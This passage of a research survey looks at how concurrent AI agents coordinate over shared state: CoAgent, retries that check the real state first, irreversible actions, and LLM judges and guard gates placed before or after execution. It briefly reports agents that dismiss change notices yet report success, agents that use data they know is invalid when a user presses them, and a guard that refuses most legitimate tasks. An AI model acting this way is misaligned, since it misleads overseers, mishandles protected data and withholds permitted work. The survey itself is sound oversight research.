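| No coordination | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Right |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 63.7 s | Right |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Right |

Locking was slow because the agents deadlocked. The canary agent needed to add a deployment to the list that the repair agent had locked, while the repair agent needed to change geo, which the canary agent had locked. The system cancelled the canary agent's work and restarted the agent. Under optimistic control, the canary agent ran to the end, failed validation and lost about 32 seconds of work, although only the image was out of date.

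### What the guarantee assumes

Lyu and colleagues give a proof sketch that the final state matches the fixed order once all agents have finished and dealt with their notices. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Each agent would succeed if it worked alone from a suitable starting state, and every possible order gives each agent such a state.
- Agents act on shared state only through registered tools, which read and change only what they declare. Agents also deal with each notice before their next action.
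- An agent that receives a notice correctly judges whether the change matters and repairs the right actions.

The first assumption excludes tasks that contradict each other, such as approving and rejecting the same loan, because no order satisfies both.

The second assumption excludes people and programs that change the same systems without going through CoAgent. It also means that agents can't run whatever commands they like. To make this restriction practical, CoAgent has a separate agent that builds new tools on request and can read the live system but not change it. In a test with 71 tasks on a Kubernetes cluster, this agent built 25 tools, and all twelve that made changes had a working undo. Reversal is fairly easy in such a system because most changes replace one setting with another, so the result is weak evidence about tools that send messages or money.

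The guarantee also covers only the final state. While CoAgent is reordering the warehouse allocations, a customer could see the wrong stock figure. CoAgent can notify the agents it manages, but not the customer.

### Results on ten pairs of conflicting tasks

Lyu and colleagues tested the protocol on ten pairs of tasks, five in a simulated office and five on a live cluster. They ran each pair ten times with each method, using the DeepSeek v4 Flash model. Speed and token figures are relative to running the agents one after the other.

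| Method | Speed | Tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about the same | 13% of trials valid |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | Correctness within 5% of serial running |

CoAgent runs 1.4 times as fast as serial execution, so it takes about 29% less time. Uncoordinated agents take about 33% less time than serial execution, so CoAgent keeps most of the gain from parallel work. This is good evidence that repair can take less time than blocking or restarting when conflicts are common.

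These results are weaker evidence about ordinary work, because every pair was built to conflict. Locking did badly because agents read widely at the start and then blocked each other's writes, and optimistic control did badly because almost every trial included a restart. If conflicts were rare, restarts would be rare too, and optimistic control would run at nearly full parallel speed.

CoAgent's errors came from the third assumption. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. An agent that wrongly dismisses a notice will probably report success, as both agents did in the original canary run, so nobody will know that the state still needs repair.

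The tests also used only two agents at a time. Larger groups would produce more notices, and so more chances to misjudge one. If each notice had an independent 5% chance of being misjudged, agents would get all of ten notices right only about 60% of the time. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such errors, which is plausible because they tested an inexpensive one.

### Reading the real state before a retry

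A repair can make things worse if the agent is wrong about what happened. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message from a web service doesn't prove that the request had no effect.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* traces this problem to early work on remote procedure calls, in which one computer sends another a request to carry out an operation. Compensations have the same problem. Suppose the software returns 50 units to stock, receives no reply and tries again. If the first request took effect, the record now shows 50 units that don't exist.

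*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a simple remedy for unclear replies. The software waits briefly, then reads the real state. If the action has taken effect, the software reports success. If the state is still unclear, it waits and checks again. If the action hasn't taken effect, it retries with the same idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request.

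They compared this method with an agent that had instructions to retry at once without checking. Both used Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulated environment, with 300 runs in total. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message:

| Fault level | Success, immediate retry | Success, check first | Duplicate actions, immediate retry | Duplicate actions, check first |
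|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |

In a second task, recording an invoice, the check reduced duplicates at the high fault level from 76% to 20%. Success hardly changed, because the final record could be right even if the agent had written it twice. The success rate also overstates safety in the customer task, where all 25 runs with the check passed at the high fault level although 5 of them contained duplicate actions.

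The remaining duplicates probably arose in part because the simulated system sometimes showed an outdated state. When a check reads that state, the action appears to have failed and the agent repeats it. In a separate comparison, agents that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for those that also retried when necessary. Mansoor and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the check and that agents should retry with care.

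### Messages, payments and disclosed data

Some effects can't be undone. Gray called actions with such effects "real" and gave the example of a cash dispenser, which can't take back money it has paid out. An agent that saves a copy of an e-mail before deleting it can restore it, but a copy can't undo sending an e-mail. In the main example in *GoEX*, an assistant sends a sensitive e-mail to the wrong person. The sender can ask the recipient to delete it, but the recipient may already have read it.

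A payment is only partly reversible, because the payer depends on the recipient to return the money and has to do without it in the meantime. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) discusses a user whose deposit no compensation can return. It argues that the system should give the user a decision instead of a rollback for such a step. It also argues that agents and people start to treat the irreversible parts of a workflow differently when the reversible parts become very easy to undo.

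Software can also treat an irreversible action as harmless. If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is reasonable for a search, but an e-mail tool may lack a compensation because nobody can unsend the message. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a safer rule. Developers classify actions in advance as fully, partly or not compensable, and those that are not compensable need explicit permission.

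CoAgent similarly makes irreversible tools wait for all agents earlier in the order. Atomix, another system for agents' tool calls, also holds irreversible effects until commit, according to *Janus* (2026). Both systems were designed around undoing mistakes, but they delay actions that can't be undone.

Few systems can undo even the reversible changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

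### Effects that others have already used

Even a perfect undo of one action leaves behind the decisions that others based on it. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, illustrate this with a flight that has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved. One customer books the last five seats. A second customer asks for three and is turned away. The first customer then cancels:

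| | Reserved seats | Rejected requests for this flight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first booking | 95 | 10 |
| After the booking, rejection and cancellation | 95 | 11 |
| If the first booking had never happened | 98 | 10 |

The cancellation worked, and the reservation system is in a valid state. But the second customer still has no seats, although five are free.

Korth and colleagues proved that compensation leaves no trace of the original action if everything others did in between would give the same result whether it ran before or after the compensation. Adding and subtracting units of stock can meet this condition, because the order doesn't affect the total. Agents work by reading a figure and then deciding what to do, which usually doesn't meet it.

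The alternative is to pass the correction on to everyone who used the wrong value. Gray describes an early proposal by Davies and Bjork for a database that would record these dependencies and send each correction along the chain. The expected overhead discouraged most people who considered it, and Graham Wood showed that the dependency information grows exponentially. CoAgent revives part of this idea. It notifies agents when a value they have read changes and lets them ignore changes that don't matter to them. In the tests, each chain had only two agents. With more agents, an undo by one agent may also disturb work others have done since, so *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* warns that the agents may have to coordinate the repair itself.

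## Does an LLM judge do better when it reviews actions before they run?

A judge agent that reviews an action before the commit can prevent a conflict, but nobody knows whether judges are more accurate then or after execution. Searches of preprints posted since mid-2025 found no study that ran the same judge on the same cases at both points. Several studies from 2026 tested language models on proposed actions. In one, the judge stopped about a quarter of the unsafe actions, and in another, a group of models stopped nearly all.

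### What changes when the judge moves

Acharya's simulation put a rule-based detector before execution and a judge after it, but a language model can work in either place. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, includes a model that reviews each action before it runs. The model receives the user's instruction, the current screen state and the proposed action. The software carries out any action the model allows. If the model finds the action unsafe or unrelated to the task, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state.

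In *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking an agent's work, a judge's authority comes from the controller that enforces its verdicts, not from the model's reliability. The controller therefore blocks an action even when the judge was wrong to reject it.

In the warehouse, suppose agent A's allocation has committed and agent B, still relying on the old stock figure, wants to take 40 units. The judge's position determines what it can find out and do:

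| | Judge before B's write | Judge after B's write |
|---|---|---|
| Can compare the 40 units with A's allocation | Yes, if it can read the current record | Yes, if it can read A's trace |
| Can confirm that the write took effect only once | No | Yes |
| Can keep other agents from reading the wrong figure | Yes | No |
| Who waits for the verdict | B, on every write | Nobody, but other agents may use the wrong figure |

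The second row matters when a tool's reply is unclear. In that case, Mansoor and colleagues read the real state before retrying. A language model can read the state if it is unstructured, such as free text, but a judge that reviews proposed actions before they run has no result to read.

A judge that reviews actions before they run can check a complete plan or one action at a time. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewing a plan requires the agent to have a complete one, while reviewing single actions also works for agents that decide as they go, but can't cover actions the agent hasn't chosen yet.

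### How often agents notice contradictions themselves

A separate judge would be unnecessary if agents reliably noticed contradictions before acting. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 238 tasks and nine models. Each task contains one contradiction that the agent's instructions don't mention. The agent succeeds if it detects the contradiction and doesn't reveal or change protected data.

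| Contradiction between | Example | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's claim and common knowledge | The user wants the import tariff for sushi and believes that sushi comes from Korea | 7% | 68% |
| The user's details and the shop's records | The e-mail address belongs to a customer with a different name | 12% | 73% |
| Older and newer records | The user asks for a phone number that is marked as no longer in use | 23% | 80% |

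Across all tasks, success ranged from about 14% for gpt-oss-120b to about 61% for GLM-5.2. Skill at one kind of contradiction didn't carry over to the others. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had the best score in the last row and the worst in the first.

Some agents noticed a contradiction and then ignored it. In one task, models correctly concluded that a phone number had expired, but GPT-5.1 and others used it anyway when the user pressed them to. A judge that reads only the records and the proposed call would not see the user's insistence, though Lyu, Zhou and colleagues didn't test one. They recommend that ordinary software enforce identity checks and permissions.

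None of these contradictions is between agents, but an outdated phone number resembles a stale read because in both cases the agent has to detect that newer information exists. Stronger models than these are now available and may detect more contradictions.

### Review of single actions

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested a judge that reads each tool call before it runs. They used 400 scenarios, such as payments and changes to file permissions, with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their company makes the tool.

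| Arm | Unsafe actions carried out | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 10.6% | n/a |
| Judge reads the agent's text | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| Judge reads the proposed call | 7.7% | 2.2% |
| Judge reads the call, and the agent can revise its plan | 7.1% | 1.7% |

The judge that read the calls prevented about 27% of the unsafe actions, and agents completed as many tasks as before. Verma and colleagues report 1,600 runs per arm, and their percentages fit a split of 1,000 runs with an unsafe option and 600 without one. If so, unsafe actions fell from 106 to 77, and the judge raised 13 false alarms.

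Both kinds of judge acted before execution, so comparing them shows the effect of what a judge reads but not the effect of timing. Over all four models, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. With Claude, however, the judge that read the text reduced unsafe actions from 8.0% to 2.4%, compared with 6.8% for the judge that read the calls. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in words, it usually doesn't make the call either.

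Other reviewers that check actions before they run block far too much. In tests with planted malicious instructions, *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found that one existing guard led to refusals in 89% to 95% of cases, and only about 1% of tasks were completed.

### Review of a whole plan

In *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviews an agent's plan before the agent takes any action. The reviewer checks that the tools exist, that their inputs are valid, and that each step has the information it needs and meets its preconditions. If the plan fails, a planner revises it, and the reviewer examines up to five versions.

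They tested this on two sets of 200 tasks, BFCL and ToolSandbox, and on 164 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. A run counts as fully valid if the test system accepts every action in it. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

| Tasks | Method | Fully valid runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | No plan | 69% | 61% |
| BFCL | Plan without review | 47% | 94% |
| BFCL | Plan with review | 94% | 94% |
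| ToolSandbox | No plan | 74% | 59% |
| ToolSandbox | Plan without review | 48% | 69% |
| ToolSandbox | Plan with review | 94% | 63% |
| Airline and shop | No plan | 95% | 43% |
| Airline and shop | Plan without review | 93% | 51% |
| Airline and shop | Plan with review | 93% | 46% |

On the first two sets, the review made runs much cleaner but didn't increase the number of tasks solved. Agents with an unreviewed plan usually recovered from their mistakes. On BFCL, 88% of the runs with an invalid action still succeeded.

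Recovery is easier when a tool rejects an invalid action without changing anything. For example, an agent that tries to delete a contact by phone number gets an error, looks up the right identifier and tries again. Most conflicts between agents produce no error, because each action is valid on its own. B's write of 20 units would pass the reviewer's checks on tools and inputs, and the whole review if the reviewer had the old stock figure. These results are therefore good evidence that a model can find malformed plans, but weak evidence that it can find conflicts.

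The airline and shop tasks showed no consistent benefit. In a follow-up with the same tasks and initial plans, the full review with GPT-5.4 did not increase the share of solved tasks. It raised the share of fully valid runs by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance, and added 177 seconds per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that customers' replies and changes to the records may make a plan outdated. Other agents working on the same records would have a similar effect.

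With the older GPT-4.1 as the reviewer, agents solved 8.5 percentage points fewer tasks. The reviewer may not have caused the drop, because agents also solved 7.3 points fewer in another arm, where software told the agent that its plan had been accepted without consulting any reviewer. An agent told that its plan was accepted may be slower to depart from it when circumstances change.

### A vote among several models

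*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses several judges to review changes to cloud systems. In one example, an agent has to free disk space and finds a folder of backups named "active". It takes the name to mean that the backups are still being made and decides to delete them, but they are the database's only restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so only a reviewer that understands the situation would object.

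For each proposal, the software estimates the risk and chooses two, four or seven reviewers. The reviewers use different language models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each one receives the proposal, the agent's evidence and a read-only copy of the relevant state. The software gives more weight to votes from reviewers with better records, and some roles have a veto. A separate gate makes the change only if the votes meet the threshold.

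He and Yu created 500 scenarios from templates and used 100 of them to set the weights and thresholds. The main results cover 120 unsafe and 250 safe scenarios from the rest, with five runs of each:

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that made the proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
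| Different models with different roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The drop from 18.5% to 0.3% overstates the benefit of a vote, because the 18.5% comes from an agent that reviewed its own proposal. The experiment didn't test a single strong, independent judge. Several copies of a small model did no better than the self-review, so adding reviewers didn't help by itself. The mixed group also included two leading models, so some of its advantage may come from better reviewers.

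The roles had a large effect. When the group had generic instructions instead, it approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and rejected 15.1% of safe ones. A judge's instructions may therefore matter as much as its position in the pipeline.

About a third of the proposals in this test were unsafe. If only 100 of 10,000 proposals (1%) were unsafe, the group would stop almost all of them, but it would also reject about 307 safe ones. Only about a quarter of its rejections would be correct.

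The median vote took 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones, and other agents can change the system in that time. At the earlier rate of one harmful change an hour, a harmful change would occur during a 4.12-second review for about one in every 870 actions. With the one-millisecond gap of a database check, this would happen for about one in 3.6 million.

He and Yu close this gap by attaching the version number of the system's state to every vote. If the state changes before the commit, the gate rejects the votes and the reviewers have to start again. Each part of the system, such as a database cluster, has its own version number to avoid constant repeats. A change in one part therefore doesn't cancel votes about another, even when the two are related. If payments and customer accounts had separate numbers, a new hold on an account would not cancel the approval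 of a refund.

### Which facts to check before acting

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that whether an agent with long-term memory needs to check a remembered fact depends on the action as well as the memory. Checking every fact before every action would be slow. An agent that remembers a delivery address from 60 days ago can probably use it for routine documents, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

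AMV-Guard uses a language model and a set of rules to list the facts an action depends on. A statistical model estimates how likely each fact is to be wrong. AMV-Guard then compares the expected loss from acting now, checking first, and declining to act.

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong. Declining costs 1 unit, a check costs 0.1, and the check gives the right answer 90% of the time. A delivery to the wrong address costs θ units. The agent acts after a check only if the check confirms the address, so the expected costs are:

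- act now: 0.1θ
- check first: 0.1 + 0.18 × 1 + 0.01θ = 0.28 + 0.01θ
- decline: 1

The 0.18 is the chance that the check rejects the address, rightly or wrongly. The 0.01 is the chance that the address is wrong but the check confirms it. The agent should act at once if θ is below about 3.1 and check first if θ is between 3.1 and 72. Above 72, it should decline without checking, because even a confirmed address leaves too much risk.

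Wang and colleagues report harmful actions alongside the share of safe actions that the gate lets through. They tested the system in two simulated environments:

| Environment | Method | Harmful actions, share of cases | Safe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | Always act | 66.7% | 100% |
| ToolSandbox | Check every fact | 23.7% | 100% |
| ToolSandbox | AMV-Guard | 0% | 100% |
| AppWorld | Always act | 18.9% | 100% |
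| AppWorld | Check every fact | 6.3% | 54.7% |
| AppWorld | AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 70.5% |

The perfect result in ToolSandbox excludes cases where the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong action from the start. Across all cases, 7.0% of runs still caused harm.

The results were more mixed on AppWorld, where the researchers used a simpler version of the gate. Harmful actions fell from 36 to 15 in 190 cases, but the gate also held back 28 of 95 safe actions. Agents completed 28.0% of tasks with the gate, compared with 35.5% without it. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad the 21 prevented actions would have been.

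The language model's list of facts is a weak point because later steps can't check a fact that the list omits. In a separate test with unfamiliar kinds of data, the list included 92.5% of the critical facts, and 15.2% of cases ended in a harmful action.

### A gate without a language model

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a gate that uses no language model. Before an agent runs a shell command, the gate checks the command's syntax, whether the program exists, and whether the installed version supports the requested options.

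On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, the gate caught 95.8% of invalid commands and flagged 10.0% of valid ones. The first two checks caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from an option that the software had failed to find in a tool's help text. When the gate didn't judge one ambiguous type of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and it still caught as many invalid commands. Four out of five commands in the test were invalid. If only 5% were invalid, about 42% of the improved version's alarms would be correct.

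The typical check took 2.55 milliseconds once the software had read the tool's help text. He and Yu's votes took roughly 570 to 1,600 times as long. But the gate tests only whether a command can run as written, so it would let the agent delete the last backups with a valid command.

Althoubi's second test is closer to a conflict between agents. It used 640 code edits and sometimes shifted the file by a line before applying them, as if another agent had inserted one. After a shift, edits that referred to line numbers damaged the file without an error message in 99.1% of cases, while edits that quoted the exact text to replace never did, because they failed when the text didn't match. The quoted text works like a commit predicate, since the edit goes ahead only if the file still contains what the agent read.

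Althoubi argues for checks before execution because a later test or reviewer may miss a silent error. That is a good reason to use an exact check that takes little compute wherever one exists. It doesn't show that a language model should review actions early, since an early reviewer can miss an error too.

### The missing experiment

The closest evidence on how timing affects a judge comes from *StepGuard* (2026), which tests guard models on both single actions and complete runs. Its own model was 84.8% accurate on single actions and 83.0% on complete runs, but the two tests used different cases, so a difference in difficulty could explain the small gap. Another guard, AgentDoG, was better than the model it was built from at judging complete runs but worse at judging single actions. A judge that evaluates complete runs well may therefore not be good at reviewing actions before they run.

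A direct test would also have to keep the judge's question the same. Mohammadi varied the evidence and the question separately, using customer-support runs with faults that left the final reply unchanged. When the judge was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all the faulty runs and none of the clean ones. When it was given the same steps but told to judge only the reply, the gap between the shares of faulty and clean runs it flagged fell from 100 to 69 percentage points.

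The experiment needs four arms, with the same judge model and the same cases:

| Arm | When the judge works | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | n/a | n/a |
| Early | Before the commit, while the action waits | The proposal, the current state and the other agents' plans |
| Late, same evidence | After the commit | Exactly what the early judge reads |
| Late, with the result | After the commit | The same evidence and the changed state |

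The second and third arms differ only in timing, and researchers could use the same saved verdicts for both. Comparing the third and fourth arms would show how much seeing the result helps the judge.

The cases should come in pairs, one with a conflict and one without. For the canary release, the harmless version could start with the right image on geo, so copying it does no damage. Each run would start from the same saved state, with other agents at work while the judge reads. After an alarm, the early arm would return the action to the agent for revision. The late arms would undo the action, notify any agents that had read the result, and then ask for the same revision.

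Three outcomes matter:

- Prevented corruption is the share of conflicts that leave shared state valid at the end, with no other agent having acted on a wrong value. The researchers should also record whether shared state was ever invalid, which only the early judge can prevent.
- False holds are safe actions that the early judge stops. Their counterpart in the late arms is a safe action that the system wrongly undoes.
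- Delay is the time agents spend waiting for a verdict. For the late judge, the researchers should also measure how long a wrong value stays visible.

About 200 conflicts per arm would be enough to distinguish an 80% rate of preventing corruption from a 90% rate by conventional statistical standards. Comparing the arms case by case could reduce that number.

The results would also show how much less accurate an early judge can be than a late one and still protect more cases. Suppose the early judge catches a share E of conflicts, the late judge catches a share L, and a share s of the late catches comes in time to avoid lasting harm. The early judge then protects more cases if E > sL. If it catches 70% and the late judge 90%, the late judge does better only when more than 78% of its catches come in time. That is plausible for the canary, but not for an e-mail a customer has already read.

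## When is an early check worth its cost?

An early check is worthwhile if its alarms do less harm than they prevent. Acharya assumes that agents can easily retry a stopped action, but the simulation didn't measure the burden of a retry or the harm from a missed conflict. Acharya also concedes that false alarms could slow down a busy system. How small the burden of a retry must be depends on how common conflicts are and how much damage a conflict does before a late check finds it.

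### A cost model for 100 conflicts

The model has four costs, all in the same unit, such as minutes of staff time:

- M is the cost of a conflict that the check misses.
- H is the cost of holding an action, including the wait and the agent's work to revise or retry it. Every alarm from an early check causes a hold, whether or not the conflict is real.
- L is the cost of catching a conflict late, which is the damage so far plus the repair.
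- F is the cost of a false alarm from a post-hoc judge, such as the time someone spends investigating a valid refund.

The rates from Acharya's simulation give these numbers for every 100 real conflicts:

| | Early detector | Judge after execution |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts caught | 65 | 66 |
| Conflicts missed | 35 | 34 |
| False alarms | about 168 | about 5 |

The total costs are therefore

early detector: 35M + (65 + 168)H = 35M + 233H

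judge: 34M + 66L + 5F

The early detector is cheaper if 66L > M + 233H − 5F, where L is the cost of a late catch, M of a miss, H of a hold, and F of a judge's false alarm. If M is 100 and H and F are both 1, the early detector is cheaper when L is above about 5. If H and F are both 10 instead, the threshold rises to about 36.

This means a missed conflict takes a staff member 100 minutes to sort out. If an agent can retry a held action in one minute, the early detector is worth using when late repairs take more than five minutes. If a person has to spend ten minutes on each held action, that threshold rises to 36 minutes.

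The early detector must also be better than no check, which would cost 100M. It prevents 65 conflicts with 233 holds, so it saves money only if 65M > 233H, or H/M < 28%. The 28% is the detector's precision. For any early check, a hold is worthwhile on average only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds H/M, the cost of a hold divided by the cost of a miss.

These thresholds depend on the judge's accuracy, which Acharya chose for the simulation. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 86% of planted faults with no false alarms. At those rates, the threshold for L rises from about 5 to 27, with the cost of a hold still at 1.

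The model also assigns full cost to the detector's misses, but the simulation completed every workflow despite them. If those misses cost nothing, the early detector would be cheaper in both examples, even if late repairs were free. The simulation's unexplained 100% completion rate therefore matters more to the comparison than the cost of a retry.

### Rare conflicts

In the simulation, 25.9% of interactions produced a conflict, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. The effect of a lower conflict rate depends on how often each check flags safe actions. If Acharya counted alarms and conflicts in the same units, the early detector stops 59% of safe actions (as calculated earlier), and the judge flags about 1.7% (5 of every 286).

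Suppose these shares and both recall rates stay the same as conflicts become rarer. The table shows each check's precision and the cost of a late catch above which the early detector is cheaper, with a miss still costing 100:

| Conflict rate | Precision, early detector | Precision, judge | Threshold for L if H = F = 1 | Threshold for L if H = F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.9% | 28% | 93% | 5 | 36 |
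| 10% | 11% | 81% | 10 | 89 |
| 5% | 6% | 67% | 19 | None |
| 1% | 1% | 28% | 88 | None |

"None" means that the threshold is above 100, so a late catch would have to cost more than a miss.

At a conflict rate of 1%, the early detector holds about 90 actions for every conflict it prevents. If a hold costs 1, the total cost per 100 conflicts is about 9,400, only slightly less than the 10,000 with no check. If a hold costs 10, the total is about 62,000.

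Even an action that passes an early check has to wait for the result. At a 1% conflict rate, 10,000 actions include 100 conflicts. If each action loses 0.1 units to waiting, waiting alone loses 1,000 units. The total loss would then be greater with the early detector than with no check, even with the smaller loss per hold.

The detector's cost is high because it raises so many false alarms, not because it acts early. Suppose an early check had the same recall but, like the predicate guard in ShiftGuard, raised no false alarms. At a 1% conflict rate and with negligible waiting time, its cost would be lower than the judge's if a late catch cost more than about 0.1.

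### Which actions need an early check

The cost of a late catch depends on how easily the system can reverse the action and how many agents or people have used the result:

L = R + nc

R is the cost of repairing the record, n is the number of readers that have acted on the wrong value, and c is the average cost of correcting each reader's actions.

In the earlier warehouse example, three agents read the wrong stock figure during the 12 seconds the judge needed. If repairing the record costs 2 and correcting each agent's work costs 5, a late catch costs L = 2 + 3 × 5 = 17. With a hold cost of 1, the early detector is cheaper at a conflict rate of 25.9%, where L must exceed 5, and the judge is cheaper at 5%, where L must exceed 19. If agents read the figure once every two minutes on average, the expected number of reads in those 12 seconds, n, falls to 0.1 and L falls to 2.5, so the judge is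 cheaper at both rates.

Once a wrong payment or e-mail has been sent, a post-hoc judge may be able to prevent almost none of the harm. Even then, not every early check is worthwhile. If conflicts are rare, a detector that stops 59% of safe actions can do more harm than the occasional wrong payment. The system needs either an exact condition for the payment or a staging area where the payment can be held.

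Applied to common actions, the model suggests these checks:

| Action | Cost of a late catch | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a record | Low until an agent acts on the value | None before the read; a test at the write that the value still holds |
| Editing a private copy of some code | Low, because nobody else has used it | Tests or a judge before the merge |
| Merging code into a shared branch | Low at first, but rises as agents build on it | Quick tests before the merge and a fuller review soon after |
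| Changing a stock figure that many agents read | High | A commit guard with an exact condition |
| Sending a payment or an e-mail | Close to the cost of a miss | An exact condition, plus a hold for review in unclear or expensive cases |

Checking every step with a language model is too slow and expensive. In tests by Ro and colleagues, a verifier made a single step take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much. When the budget is limited, their system prioritizes the last step, then the first, then the middle steps that combine the most inputs. This order suits a workflow that produces one answer. When agents change shared state, the system should prioritize steps whose effects other agents will use or nobody can undo, wherever they come in the workflow.

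### Blocking and parallel checks in agent frameworks

Agent frameworks let developers decide whether an agent waits for a check. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes hooks, functions that run at set points in an agent's work. By default, the agent waits for the hook to finish, and a hook that runs before a tool call can deny the call. A developer can also make a hook asynchronous so the agent continues immediately. An asynchronous hook can't block anything, so Anthropic recommends it only for tasks such as logging and notifications. A conflict detector run this way could report conflicts but not prevent them.

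If hooks disagree, a denial overrides any permission. This rule is safe, but false alarms accumulate across hooks. Three independent checks that each block 2% of safe actions would together block almost 6%.

By default, OpenAI's agent framework checks a user's request while the agent runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time a check flags a problem. A developer can change one setting to make the agent wait for the check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends waiting when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and running both in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

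In OpenAI's agent framework, checks on the request run only for the first agent and checks on the output run only for the agent that produces the final answer, so neither covers the whole pipeline. OpenAI therefore advises developers to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect". The framework has separate checks that run before and after each call to a developer's own tools. In the JavaScript version, these don't cover the built-in tools for running shell commands, applying code changes or operating a computer, even though agents can use those tools to change shared files and live systems.

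LangChain, another framework, lets developers choose which tools need a person's approval. In the main example in LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the agent can read data freely but must pause before it writes a file or runs a database command. Developers can reduce the number of pauses by adding a function that examines each call. One example pauses only for file writes outside the agent's workspace, and another only for database commands that don't start with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading data. The second rule is only approximate, because some databases allow a SELECT command to call a function that changes data.

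LangChain's function for deciding whether to pause a tool call for review can fail if it depends on shared state. LangChain runs the function again after the reviewer answers, and if it no longer triggers a pause, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, a function might pause any allocation larger than the current stock. With 10 units left, agent B requests 40, and a reviewer rejects the request. If a delivery has meanwhile raised the stock to 100, the function no longer triggers a pause and B gets its 40 units. LangChain says the function must give the same result for the same call, so it should depend only on the call itself, and any check against the current stock should be part of the write that allocates the units.

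These settings determine when the developer's check runs and whether it can stop an action, but they don't detect conflicts by themselves. The developer still has to give the check access to shared state or to other agents' plans.

### Locks, judges and accepted errors in a coding project

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had hundreds of agents build a web browser together. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the first design, in which agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Waiting for the lock reduced the output of 20 agents to that of one to three, according to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*.

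The team then tried optimistic concurrency control. This was simpler and reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin blames this on the lack of a hierarchy, which no method of detecting conflicts would have fixed.

The next design separated planners from workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the work should continue. Lin reports that the team later removed the judge because agents were reasonably good at completing their instructions. The removal is weak evidence against using judges to detect conflicts, because this judge decided whether the work was finished.

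The team also removed an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and merged all the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. At its peak, the final system made about 1,000 commits an hour. A judge that took 12 seconds per commit and handled one at a time could approve only 300 an hour.

Requiring perfectly correct code before every commit also slowed the system. A single typo could stop all the agents, and many of them then tried to fix the same error and interfered with each other. The team accepted a small, steady rate of errors, which other agents usually fixed soon after. Lin recommends that an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and repair the remaining errors before a release.

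The cost model supports this choice. Holding one commit could disrupt many agents, while late repairs were easy because the code was simple to change and nobody outside the project relied on it. The same policy would be dangerous for payments. Even for code, the evidence is limited, because Lin gives no error rates or controlled comparison of the designs. The team also expected the browser to have flaws and didn't intend it for outside use.

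### Running ahead while a check is pending

Speculative execution, in which agents work ahead while a check is pending, reduces the time lost to waiting, as long as the system can keep the new work private.

Sherlock, the system by Ro and colleagues described earlier, works this way. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, running ahead cut the average time to finish the last step by 62.9%. It cut the time to a verified result, which a payment would have to wait for, by only 48.7%. The gain also varied between runs. Among the slowest runs on a set of mathematics problems, the time to a verified result fell by only 5.5%.

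If the verifier changes a result for instructions or tool use, Sherlock compares the old and new text with a quick similarity measure and keeps the later work if the two are close enough. Such measures were no better than chance for code and mathematics, so Sherlock discards all the later work when one of those results changes. They would also be unsafe for stock levels, because "20 units available" looks very similar to "10 units available".

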